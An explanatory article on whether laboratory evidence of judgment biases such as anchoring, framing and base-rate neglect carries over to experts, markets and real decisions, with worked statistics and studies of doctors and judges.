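# Whether laboratory findings on judgment biases hold for experts, markets and high-stakes decisions

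## What laboratory bias studies show and why their reach is disputed

A judgment bias is a systematic departure of people's judgments or choices from a stated standard, such as the laws of probability or consistency between answers. Psychologists have catalogued such biases since the early 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began publishing short experiments in which people misjudged probabilities and quantities in predictable ways. Most participants in this research have been students and, later, online volunteers. Writers on law, finance and politics now cite the results to explain what judges, investors and ministers do, but economists and psychologists have argued for decades over whether the results can be applied this way.

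Judgment biases matter to economists largely because they are systematic. Random errors, some too high and some too low, would cancel out in a large group, so an economist predicting average behavior could ignore them. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, recalls this argument as a standard defence of the assumption that people choose rationally. In his view, Tversky and Kahneman refuted it because their participants tended to err in the same direction.

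### What a bias experiment looks like

Researchers usually split people into groups and ask each group the same question with one detail changed. The answers show a bias if people respond to a detail that should make no difference or ignore one that should matter. The gap between the groups' answers gives the effect size, or how large the bias is.

Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary or irrelevant number on a later estimate, is the plainest example of this design. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

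Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when interpreting new evidence. In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants read personality sketches supposedly drawn at random from 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group was told that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. For any given sketch, the odds on "engineer" should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44 times higher in the first group, but the two groups gave almost the same probabilities. One sketch, of a capable and well-liked man called Dick, gave no clue to his occupation, and both groups judged him 50 percent likely to be an engineer. Without a sketch, the groups answered 70 and 30 percent, which shows that they understood the proportions but stopped using them when they had a description,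 even an uninformative one.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts or question differently. The best-known example is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Most people in one group chose to save 200 lives for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving 600. A second group read the same options described by how many people would die, and most chose the gamble.

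Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Thaler finds the idea in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that pain is almost always sharper than the corresponding pleasure. Researchers often infer loss aversion from the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it.

Overconfidence has several meanings, but the useful one for forecasts is stating probabilities more extreme than the record justifies. This is a failure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Researchers can measure it by asking people for a range that they are 98 percent sure contains the true value of some quantity. If people were well calibrated, the true value would fall outside their ranges 2 percent of the time, but in most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it did so about 30 percent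 of the time.

The form of the question changed the result. One group named values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each value so that the truth would fall beyond it 10 percent of the time. The truth actually fell beyond these values 24 percent of the time. A second group saw the first group's median answers and stated the odds that the truth fell beyond each one. They gave an average probability of 34 percent to events that happened 26 percent of the time, so their estimates were, if anything, too cautious.

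### The mammography problem

Researchers test for base-rate neglect with a standard question, which they have given to doctors, students and forecasters. One percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. Mammograms are positive for 80 percent of women who have it and 9.6 percent of women who do not. A 40-year-old woman tests positive in routine screening. How likely is it that she has breast cancer?

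Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, and divides it by the share who test positive for any reason:

- Cancer and a positive test: 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008
- No cancer and a positive test: 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.09504
- Probability of cancer given a positive test: 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.09504) ≈ 0.078, or about 7.8 percent

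Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 99 to 1, so even a modest rate of false alarms yields far more false positives than true positives. The answer surprises people because the test looks accurate. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites a 1982 report by David Eddy that 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive test between 70 and 80 percent, roughly ten times too high.

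Gigerenzer and Hoffrage doubted that such answers reveal a defect of the mind. They restated the problem as counts of cases, which is how a doctor without books might meet it. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 8 of those show the symptom; of the 990 others, 95 show it too. The answer is 8 out of 103, again about 7.8 percent, and it takes one addition and one division. They argued that a pocket calculator can multiply even though it produces garbage when someone feeds it binary numbers. When they presented problems as counts, people with no statistical training reached up to half of their answers by a Bayesian method, which is a large improvement but still far from mastery. The claim that "doctors neglect base rates" is therefore incomplete without saying how the numbers were presented to them.

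Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, later gave the same problem to students in Nairobi and offered them more than a month's income for a correct answer. Other researchers have given it to superforecasters, people chosen for being among the most accurate in a forecasting tournament.

### Errors and preferences

The mammography problem has a correct answer, so someone who says 75 percent has made a mistake. Other findings called biases concern preferences, such as how much risk to accept or how generous to be to a stranger, which have no correct answer. Enke and colleagues chose only tasks with an objectively correct answer. Their review of earlier work supports this choice, because it shows that behavior in preference tasks and strategic games often changes dramatically as the financial stakes rise.

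The ultimatum game is one example. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Responders often refuse offers of less than a fifth of the pot, but with large sums, play moves toward what self-interest predicts. A responder who would refuse one dollar out of ten may accept a thousand out of ten thousand because refusing out of pride now costs more money, not because the responder has corrected a miscalculation.

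Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, wrote this trade-off as a formula:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here U is the satisfaction a person gets from action a, W is the part that comes from wealth, and M is the moral cost or benefit. The stakes v affect both parts, while the strength of the social norm n and the degree of scrutiny s affect only the moral part. Scrutiny is unusually high in a laboratory because an experimenter is watching. Levitt and List expect that concern for wealth typically grows relative to concern for fairness as v rises. A choice between a stock fund and a bond fund has no moral part, so M drops out and their model predicts no such shift.

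In *Homo economicus evolves* (2008), Levitt and List report that sports card dealers in a laboratory rewarded generous buyers with better cards than they had to supply. In their ordinary trade, unaware that anyone was studying them, the same dealers behaved far more selfishly. This is good evidence that laboratory generosity can mislead, but little evidence about whether the dealers would solve the mammography problem any better in their ordinary trade.

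Framing effects don't fit neatly into either of the two kinds. Thaler gives a pair of choices that Tversky and Kahneman put to their participants. Offered a sure gain of $240 or a 25 percent chance of $1,000, 84 percent took the sure gain. Offered a sure loss of $750 or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000, 87 percent took the gamble. Each choice is defensible as a matter of taste. But together, the two popular options amount to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760, while the two unpopular ones amount to a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. The unpopular pair is better by $10 whatever happens. When the researchers offered people the two totals, everyone chose the better one. So a framing effect can count as an error even if neither answer is wrong on its own, because the answers are inconsistent with each other.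 Loss aversion alone need not involve any inconsistency, since some people may really mind losses more than they value equal gains.

### Why critics doubt that the results carry over

Critics doubt the external validity of laboratory bias studies, which is how far their results hold for other people, tasks, settings and times. Economists have pressed this doubt hardest.

One objection to generalizing from laboratory findings is that experts know better. Milton Friedman argued in 1953, in a passage that Thaler quotes, that one could predict an expert billiard player well by supposing he "made his shots as if he knew the complicated mathematical formulas". The player need not know the formulas, but he would not be an expert if he could not somehow get the same results. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Tell Us About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2006) add that markets involve self-selection,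 because people choose whether and how heavily to take part, whereas an experimenter assigns the roles. The most skilled people tend to enter a market, while those prone to bad decisions adapt, leave, stay out, or trade where safeguards protect them.

A student who misjudges the number of African countries in the United Nations also loses almost nothing by it. Critics reply that people try harder when it matters, and Enke and colleagues quote Thaler's 1986 summary of their position: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Experimental economists criticized psychologists for paying participants nothing. Other economists later objected that the experimenters' own payments, a couple of hours' wages, were still too small.

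Practice is also supposed to reduce errors. In many experiments, participants answer an unfamiliar question only once. Levitt and List argue that experience often reduces the errors found in laboratories, that experiments may be too short for participants to gain it, and that participants cannot consult friends or specialists, as they would about a mortgage.

According to the argument from markets, individuals may err, but their errors don't matter for prices because of arbitrage. Arbitrage is trading against a mispriced asset in a way that earns a profit and moves the price toward its value. If enough well-funded traders do this, prices will look as they would if every investor judged well, even if most judge badly.

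The samples are also narrow. Most participants come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and many are undergraduates. Levitt and List urge "great caution" in extending laboratory results to other populations and situations.

These critics still think it quite likely that qualitative findings generalize even when the magnitudes do not, including in the experiments they criticize most. On this view, a bias found in students will usually run in the same direction in traders or officials, but its measured size deserves much less trust.

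### Why others expect the errors everywhere

Tversky and Kahneman traced judgment biases to ordinary mental shortcuts. People judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type, or by how easily examples come to mind. They keep using these shortcuts because they usually work, and seniority or high pay does not stop them. Tversky and Kahneman reported that even experienced research psychologists put far too much faith in small samples. Statistical training removed elementary mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of red, but the same researchers still made errors on subtler problems when they relied on intuition.

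*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman's fullest reply to the economists, includes an experiment on 72 physicians at a meeting of the California Medical Association. The doctors chose between two cancer treatments, one with a better chance of survival and one with a longer life for those who survived. When they were given the overall chances, 68 percent preferred the longer life. When they were first told that the tumor had a 25 percent chance of being treatable, and then what each treatment would do if it was, 68 percent preferred the better chance of survival. The overall probabilities were the same in both versions. The patients were imaginary, so the experiment is evidence about experts but not about high-stakes decisions.

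On the effect of higher stakes, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "incentives do not operate by magic". Rewards make people attend more closely and think for longer, which helps if carelessness caused the error. Tversky and Kahneman compared other errors to a visual illusion, which persists even when viewers are offered money to see correctly. Viewers need a ruler or a different drawing to avoid the error.

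Learning depends chiefly on quick and accurate feedback. Managers and politicians often lack it because results come late and have many causes, and because nobody sees what the rejected option would have brought. Some researchers have also argued that anyone who says a market corrects an error bears the burden of proof and should name the mechanism.

Thaler adds that the appeals to stakes and to practice conflict, because people have generally had the least practice at the decisions with the highest stakes. People buy milk twice a week and get good at it, but they choose a career, a spouse or a retirement plan a few times at most.

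Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people mostly obey the rules of rational choice when a problem's structure is transparent and often break them when it is not, so this position does not predict that every bias will appear at full strength in every setting. A trading firm that adds up all its positions each evening does the addition that removed the framing effect in Thaler's example, though its traders may be no wiser than the students. Tversky and Kahneman also granted that incentives sometimes improve decisions, that experienced people often do better than novices, and that competition can cancel some errors, but they wrote that whether any of this happens in a given case is a matter for observation.

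The two camps therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. They differ mainly over what to assume before anyone has checked whether a bias is present in a given case. Neither assumption can replace direct evidence when a claim concerns a particular judge, official, market or forecaster.

### The order of checks

The disputed points can be considered one at a time once the claim is written out, including which bias it concerns, which people it covers, and whether it is about only the bias's direction or also its size.

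1. Who decides? The best evidence is the same experiment run on people in that profession and on ordinary participants.
2. What is at stake for them, and is the bias an error that effort could fix, or a preference that a higher price could change?
3. What feedback do they get, how soon, and on how many similar decisions?
4. What institution do they act in? A committee, a market or a review procedure may correct an individual's error, pass it on or enlarge it.
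5. What do records of their real decisions show, and could something other than the bias have produced the same pattern?
6. Which countries and cultures does the evidence come from, and does the decision-maker belong to one of them?

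## Stating the claim and choosing a test

"Experts are biased too" is almost impossible to prove wrong, because some expert has surely misjudged something. A testable version names the bias, the people, the task, the setting and the size. Here is an invented example:

> In a survey, the share of health officials who approve a vaccination program will be at least 10 percentage points higher when they read its success rate than when they read the matching failure rate.

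The bias here is a framing effect. The minimum size matters because a large enough sample can detect a gap of half a point, and few people mean a gap that small when they call officials biased. It also makes it possible to show that the claim is false. Changing any part of the claim makes a new claim, which needs its own evidence. For example, a survey result does not settle what officials do with a real funding request, and a framing effect does not show that the same officials neglect base rates.

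### What "it holds for experts" can mean

Someone who says that a bias holds for experts may mean any of these:

- **Officials show the bias.** Those who read the success rate approve the program more often than those who read the failure rate.
- **The bias is as large in officials as in other people.** This needs a comparison with citizens who answered the same question.
- **The bias changes officials' real decisions.** This needs evidence from their work, where they may see both rates, a colleague may object, or a rule may leave them no choice.

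People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of another. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with imaginary patients shows a framing effect in doctors, but it doesn't show that framing changed any real patient's treatment.

The size of a bias can also differ from its practical importance. If officials are half as biased as citizens but decide thousands of cases a year, their bias may still change many outcomes. A large bias found in a survey may change no outcomes if the law determines the decision.

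### What each test controls and misses

Economists have worked out in some detail what separates a laboratory result from behavior in ordinary life. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, writes the gap as a sum, which in words is:

effect in the laboratory − effect in ordinary life = people + task + awareness + participation

The "people" term is the part of the gap that comes from studying students instead of, say, officials. The "task" term comes from using an artificial exercise, the "awareness" term from subjects knowing that someone is watching, and the "participation" term from only some people agreeing to take part.

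Different experiments remove different terms. Recruiting officials for a laboratory-style exercise removes the "people" term, and giving them their real task also removes the "task" term. Randomizing the documents they receive at work, without telling them, removes all four. Records of real decisions also cover the relevant people in their usual setting, but nobody assigned the wording at random.

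| Test | What it controls | What it misses | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired experiment on officials and citizens | The wording, and the task for both groups | Real consequences, colleagues, unobserved behavior | Officials show the bias; it is as large in them |
| Experiment at work that officials know about | The wording, within a real task | Officials who decline; extra care under observation | Officials show the bias in their own task |
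| Experiment at work that officials don't know about | The wording, with ordinary attention | Other offices and times | The bias changes real decisions there |
| Records of real decisions | Nothing by design | Other differences between the cases | The bias changes real decisions, if the cases were otherwise alike |

A paired experiment may not isolate the difference between people, even though both groups answer the same question. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013) explain why in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*. Suppose officials and citizens are equally biased in ordinary life. If officials take more care because researchers are watching, or if only the most careful officials agree to take part, the survey will show a gap that does not exist outside it. The same effects can also hide a real gap.

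In one experiment, Costa Rican chief executives were more trusting than students in a game played for money. The executives may be more trusting people, but they may also have been more sensitive to being observed, or the sums may have been too small for them to care about.

Volunteering can affect measures of judgment too. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a study in which Slonim and colleagues had nearly all of the 892 students in an introductory economics class complete a set of tasks during class. Those who later took part in a laboratory experiment tended to have made more consistent choices. If the same is true of officials, a survey of volunteers will understate framing effects among all officials, because a framing effect is a kind of inconsistency.

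An experiment at work avoids these problems, but it depends on conditions that are easier to enforce in a laboratory. If a ministry randomizes the wording of its program summaries, officials have to read the version they receive, colleagues with different versions must not compare them, and the researchers need to see every decision. The result is also specific to one place and time. In List's example, a policymaker cannot use a retailer's 2026 experiment on customers in Atlanta to predict what customers in Phoenix will do in 2030. Interventions can also have weaker effects when they are used more widely. Nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented), for example, had smaller effects in government programs than in academic studies.

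In existing records, the way a program is described may depend on how well it works. Officials' staff may describe strong programs by their success rate and weak ones by their failure rate. Programs described by their success rate would then win approval more often even if nobody paid attention to the wording. Analysts of existing data also have more room than experimenters to pick a favorable result. List cites two reviews of thousands of hypothesis tests in 25 leading journals. They found selective reporting considerably more severe in studies of existing data than in experiments.

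### Reading a paired experiment

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 citizens and 80 officials the vaccination question, with half of each group reading the success rate and the other half the failure rate. Among citizens, 70 percent approve after reading the success rate and 50 percent after reading the failure rate, a framing effect of 20 points. Among officials, 60 and 50 percent approve, an effect of 10 points.

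The data do not support the conclusion that officials are half as biased as citizens, that they are unbiased, or that they are just as biased. The officials' 10-point effect is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the two groups' effects, but a nonsignificant result does not show that an effect or a difference is zero.

The standard error of a gap between two percentages, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample by chance, is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂. This gives:

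- Citizens' effect: √(0.7 × 0.3/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 3.0 points
- Officials' effect: √(0.6 × 0.4/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 11.1 points
- Difference between the two effects: √(3.0² + 11.1²) ≈ 11.5 points

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. For the officials' own effect, it runs from about −12 to +32 points, so the survey does not even establish that officials show the bias. For the difference between the groups, it runs from about −12.5 to +32.5 points. That range includes a difference of 20 points, which would mean officials are unbiased, and a difference of −10, which would mean the wording shifts officials by 30 points, 1.5 times as much as it shifts citizens.

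The survey was unlikely to detect a difference between officials and citizens in the effect of wording. If the true difference were 10 points, its power, or chance of giving a significant result, would be only about 14 percent. Even if the wording had no effect on officials, that chance would be only about 41 percent. To reach the conventional 80 percent power for a 10-point difference, the researchers would need about 2,800 officials, or about 770 if they already knew the citizens' effect exactly.

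Power this low is common. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, cite an estimate that the average study in political science has 11 percent power. Kertzer's meta-analysis comparing political elites with ordinary citizens, which they re-examined, relies mainly on counting how many differences are significant. Guntermann and Lenz add that such counts can mislead when a treatment moved neither group, perhaps because nobody read it carefully. The lack of a difference is then weak evidence that the groups would respond alike to a treatment that worked.

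Researchers who want to show that officials are as biased as citizens should decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore. The interval for the difference must then lie entirely within that margin. With a margin of 5 points, no number of officials would be enough here, because the citizens' effect alone is uncertain by about 6 points in each direction.

### How much effects vary between groups and designs

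Adding participants reduces chance error, but an effect's true size can still vary between populations or study designs. This variation is called heterogeneity. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) measures it with τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects across studies.

An ordinary confidence interval around an average effect shows how precisely researchers know the average. Someone applying the finding to a new group needs a prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in that group is likely to fall:

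average effect ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

SE, the standard error of the average, shrinks as studies accumulate, but τ does not. Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025) gives four examples in which a conclusion drawn from an average effect changed once the analysis accounted for heterogeneity.

Holzmeister and colleagues separated two sources of variation in projects where many teams tested the same hypothesis. The median τ was 0.06 when teams ran the same design on different populations, and 0.23 when researchers randomly assigned people from one population to different designs. Both are in units of Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of individual answers.

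Suppose the average framing effect is d = 0.40, roughly as large as the citizens' 20-point shift, and that researchers know this average almost exactly. The prediction intervals are then:

- Same design, new population: 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.06, or 0.28 to 0.52
- New design, same population: 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.23, or −0.05 to 0.85

A new population asked the same question would almost certainly show the bias at a similar size, but a different test might show an effect twice as large or none at all. These figures suggest that someone applying a laboratory finding to an official should worry at least as much about the change of task as about the change of people. A ministry's funding request differs from a survey question in length, layout and how much else the official knows.

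Heterogeneity also makes any single significant result weaker evidence. Holzmeister and colleagues consider a hypothesis with a 30 percent chance of being true, tested in a study with 90 percent power. If effects do not vary, a significant result raises that chance to 88.5 percent. If heterogeneity doubles the study's real uncertainty, the chance that the hypothesis holds for the average population and design rises to only 49.2 percent. Most of this difference comes from false positives, because when true effects vary this much around an average of zero, about a third of studies will find a significant effect in one direction or the other.

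The estimates are uncertain, especially the 11 estimates of variation between designs, which come from only two papers. In one of them, *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber and colleagues used 45 designs to test whether competition affects moral behavior, and the results differed by more than chance could explain. The 70 estimates of variation between populations come from 13 papers, but the participants were mostly students in Western countries. Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson object in *Measuring Population Heterogeneity Requires Heterogeneous Populations* (2025) that any such estimate depends on which populations researchers choose to sample.

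To support this objection, they pointed to a study of several biases in ten online samples and one laboratory sample. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the study's data in their *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al.*, using H, the factor by which heterogeneity inflates a study's standard error. For the framing effect, H was 3.0 with all participants and 1.6 without those who failed attention checks. For the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it, H was 1.7 in both cases.

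Much of the apparent difference in framing effects between populations may therefore have come from how many people were paying attention. The reply concedes that the samples in the original review were too similar to settle the matter. Students in different Western countries may resemble each other, but that is little evidence about judges or ministers.

### When nobody has tested the people in question

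Often no one has run an experiment on the relevant profession, and the only guide is how well laboratory results have carried over in general. Levitt and List argue against assuming that they carry over, because the laboratory differs from ordinary life in five ways: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, how the people who decide are selected, and the stakes.

Levitt and List draw much of their evidence from games about generosity. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In one experiment, 46 percent of players gave away at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16 percent did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. In another study, people who had never donated to certain charities gave those charities 60 percent of their money in a laboratory.

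Like the sports card dealers' behavior, these findings provide little evidence about errors of judgment, but Levitt and List's point about context applies to judgment too. People bring their own experience to a task, and the experimenter cannot remove it. The Orma in Kenya, for example, recognized a game about contributing to a common pot as a *harambee*, their system of collecting contributions for a school or road, and gave generously. An official who reads about an imaginary vaccination program may likewise think of a real one.

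The behavioral economist Colin Camerer wrote the best-known reply. As Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) summarize it in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, he argued that the five features matter less than Levitt and List suggest and that experimenters can change most of them to match a setting of interest. He saw no evidence that experiments built to resemble a particular setting fail to predict behavior there. He also found that laboratory estimates of loss aversion differed from field estimates by about as much as they differed from one another.

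Al-Ubaydli and List answered that laboratory participants always know about the study and have always agreed to join it, and that a laboratory cannot remove either feature. But they admitted that they had found little sign of selection in their own field experiments with volunteers. Camerer's comparison of estimates is fair to laboratories, but it is of limited help to anyone who wants to apply a specific estimate. If two laboratories' estimates of loss aversion differ, neither can be safely applied to a particular trader.

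Camerer argued that many experiments do not need to generalize. In what he called the scientific view, researchers run experiments to find general principles and do not claim that the results will hold in any particular setting. He agreed that external validity is crucial in the policy view, which concerns what will happen in a particular place. A claim about how a given official or court behaves belongs to the policy view, so Camerer and his opponents would ask for the same evidence to support it.

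Kessler and Vesterlund argue that the two sides mostly disagreed about the size of an effect, since Levitt and List had already granted that its direction is likely to generalize. The direction carries over as long as no difference between the laboratory and the new setting reverses it, which is a much weaker requirement than the effect staying the same size. Kessler and Vesterlund knew of no case in which scrutiny, stakes or the other disputed features had reversed a result.

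Laboratory and field experiments can produce opposite results because their procedures differ. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. Laboratory experiments found that Dutch auctions raised less money than sealed-bid auctions, while a field experiment found that they raised more. The price fell by up to 2 percent of its maximum every second in the laboratory, but by about 5 percent a day in the field. When other researchers slowed the clock in a laboratory, Dutch auctions raised more there too.

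Kessler and Vesterlund conclude that the first experiments left out an important feature of the decision and that laboratory methods were not at fault. That defense is reasonable, but anyone who had relied on the early results to choose an auction would still have chosen the wrong one. The example also suggests checking, before applying a result, whether the experiment fixed some feature of the real decision, such as its pace, at an unrealistic level.

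Psychologists have tried to measure how often laboratory results carry over to the field. In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) compared laboratory and field effects on 38 topics, including aggression, leadership style and memory, and found considerable agreement. In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, Mitchell (2012) extended the comparison to 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses and found that agreement was more uneven. Laboratory results from industrial and organizational psychology, the study of people at work, predicted field results most reliably, while those from social psychology changed direction in the field most often.

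Part of the reason is that social psychology laboratories report more small effects, as The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted in its account of Mitchell's work. A small change can reverse the direction of an effect that is close to zero. Mitchell's comparison therefore gives some reason to trust the direction of a large effect more than that of a small one. The 20-point anchoring effect in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment is an example of a large effect.

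These comparisons cover whole research topics, so they give only a rough starting estimate for any one bias. The Psychologist reported that even within workplace research, laboratory findings on performance evaluations carried over less well than findings on other topics. Rating an employee is a judgment task, so the good overall record of workplace research gives only limited support to a claim about how managers rate their staff.

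## Checking evidence on judges, doctors and other professionals

Most of the direct evidence about experts comes from vignette experiments, in which professionals read a short written case and say what they would decide. Researchers sometimes give lay people the same case to see whether training and experience make a difference.

### Probability problems for scientists and doctors

In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked 84 research psychologists at professional meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had confirmed a theory, with a test statistic of z = 2.23 (anything above 1.96 counts as significant). The psychologists then estimated how likely a repeat of the experiment on 10 more people was to give a significant result on its own, using a one-tailed test that requires only 1.645. Their median estimate was 85 percent.

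The right answer is closer to one half. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, the expected z grows with the square root of the sample size, so with 10 people instead of 20 it is 2.23 × √(10/20) ≈ 1.58. That is just short of the 1.645 needed to pass the test, and the chance of passing is about 47 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because results that reach significance tend to overstate the true effect. Research psychologists routinely plan repeat experiments, so unfamiliarity can't explain the error. But the study had no lay comparison group, so it doesn't show whether statistical training had reduced the error.

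Doctors have also been tested on a simpler version of the mammography problem. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so a positive result means roughly a 2 percent chance of disease. Only 11 respondents gave that answer, while 27 said 95 percent. When Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in Boston for *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), 14 of 61 respondents got it right, and 95 percent was again the most common answer. The share of correct answers rose from 18 to 23 percent, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so these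 samples are too small to tell whether doctors had improved.

Medical training seems to matter less here than the form of the question. For *Are Humans Good Intuitive Statisticians After All?* (1996), Cosmides and Tooby gave Stanford students the original wording, and 12 percent answered correctly. Another group saw the numbers restated as counts of people, and 76 percent answered correctly. The student groups were small too, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits what Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found.

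Doctors' answers also vary from one occasion to the next. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases based on real patients. Five cases appeared twice. The two estimates differed by more than 10 percentage points in 38 percent of the repeats, and by more than 20 points in 13 percent. This inconsistency is not a bias, but it makes a doctor's answer to a single case a poor guide to how biased that doctor is.

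### Wording and order

In the best-known framing experiment on doctors, reported in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 424 radiologists, along with patients and business students, to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave the better chance of being alive after five years, but some patients would die during or soon after the operation. Some respondents read that 90 of every 100 surgical patients live through this period, and others read that 10 die. Tversky and Kahneman later reported that 18 percent of respondents chose radiation when given the survival figure and 44 percent when given the mortality figure. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients, although the question was close to the radiologists' own field.

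Judges show framing effects as well. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018), in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, ran eight experiments on more than a thousand sitting judges. They tested for four patterns that psychologists attribute to loss aversion: choices that depend on the starting point, attachment to the status quo, the endowment effect, and taking risks to avoid a sure loss. They found all four in how the judges evaluated legal cases.

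There is good evidence that judges show framing effects, but an earlier experiment suggests that these effects may be smaller than in lay people. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five biases and found all five. The judges appeared somewhat less susceptible than lay people to framing. They also did somewhat better on the inverse fallacy, which means confusing the probability of the evidence if a claim is true with the probability that the claim is true given the evidence.

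Professional philosophers are a hard test of whether careful thinkers escape framing and order effects. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave them a version of the disease problem and a set of trolley problems, which ask whether someone may kill one person to save several. The wording of the disease problem changed the philosophers' answers, and so did the order of the trolley problems. Both effects were as large as in a comparison group of other academics. They were no smaller among philosophers who knew the puzzles, claimed expertise on them or reported a settled opinion beforehand. Making people wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects either.

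This is unusually good evidence because the people in the comparison group were also academics and differed mainly in not being philosophers. But it comes from quick survey answers, whereas a philosopher who writes about trolley problems spends months on an argument and then hears from critics who prefer the other description.

### Irrelevant numbers

In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and business students to tour a house and estimate its price. Everyone received a packet that included the prices of comparable houses, and only the list price differed between packets. In the first of two experiments, raising the list price by $18,000 raised the agents' average estimate by about $7,400 and the students' by about $8,600, or 41 and 48 percent of the increase. The students admitted that the list price had influenced them, but the agents denied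 it.

The most extensive work on anchoring in experts concerns judges. Guthrie and colleagues gave federal magistrate judges a case about a person badly injured by a delivery truck. The defendant admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss that claimed the case was worth less than the $75,000 minimum for federal court. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports that nearly all the judges rejected this frivolous motion. Yet those who had considered it awarded $882,000 on average, 29 percent less than the $1,249,000 average among the others.

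The same researchers also gave judges numbers that they have a duty to ignore. Judges who learned of a settlement demand, which the rules of evidence exclude, moved their awards toward it. Bankruptcy judges set a higher interest rate when they knew the original loan's rate was 21 percent, even after being reminded that the Supreme Court considered the original rate irrelevant. Administrative law judges heard that a victim of workplace discrimination had seen a similar case on a television court show. Their median award was $6,250 when she gave no figure and $50,000 when she mentioned that the person on the show had won $415,300.

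Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, converted these results and others to Cohen's d:

| Participants | Number they saw | Compared with | Sample | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US magistrate judges | $75,000 threshold in a motion | No number | 116 | 0.42 |
| US judges | Settlement demand they had to ignore | No number | 100 and 75 | 0.58 and 0.86 |
| US bankruptcy judges | Original interest rate on a loan | No number | 103 | 0.37 |
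| US administrative law judges | Award on a television show | No number | 82 | 0.69 |
| Canadian and US judges | Legal cap on damages | No cap | 112 and 58 | 0.46 and 0.95 |
| German judges and prosecutors | Sentencing demand described as random | A lower demand | 39 | 0.71 |
| German junior lawyers | Sentencing demand set by dice | A lower demand | 52 | 0.80 |

The German and American figures are not directly comparable, because comparing a high number with a low one usually produces a larger effect than comparing a number with none.

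These experiments also differ in how irrelevant the number was. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that most of their anchors could have been informative. A plaintiff who would settle for $175,000 may have a weak case, and a borrower who paid 21 percent may be a bad risk. A judge who uses such a number may be breaking a legal rule without making an error of reasoning. The researchers say that only the dice experiment gives direct evidence that obviously meaningless numbers affect judges.

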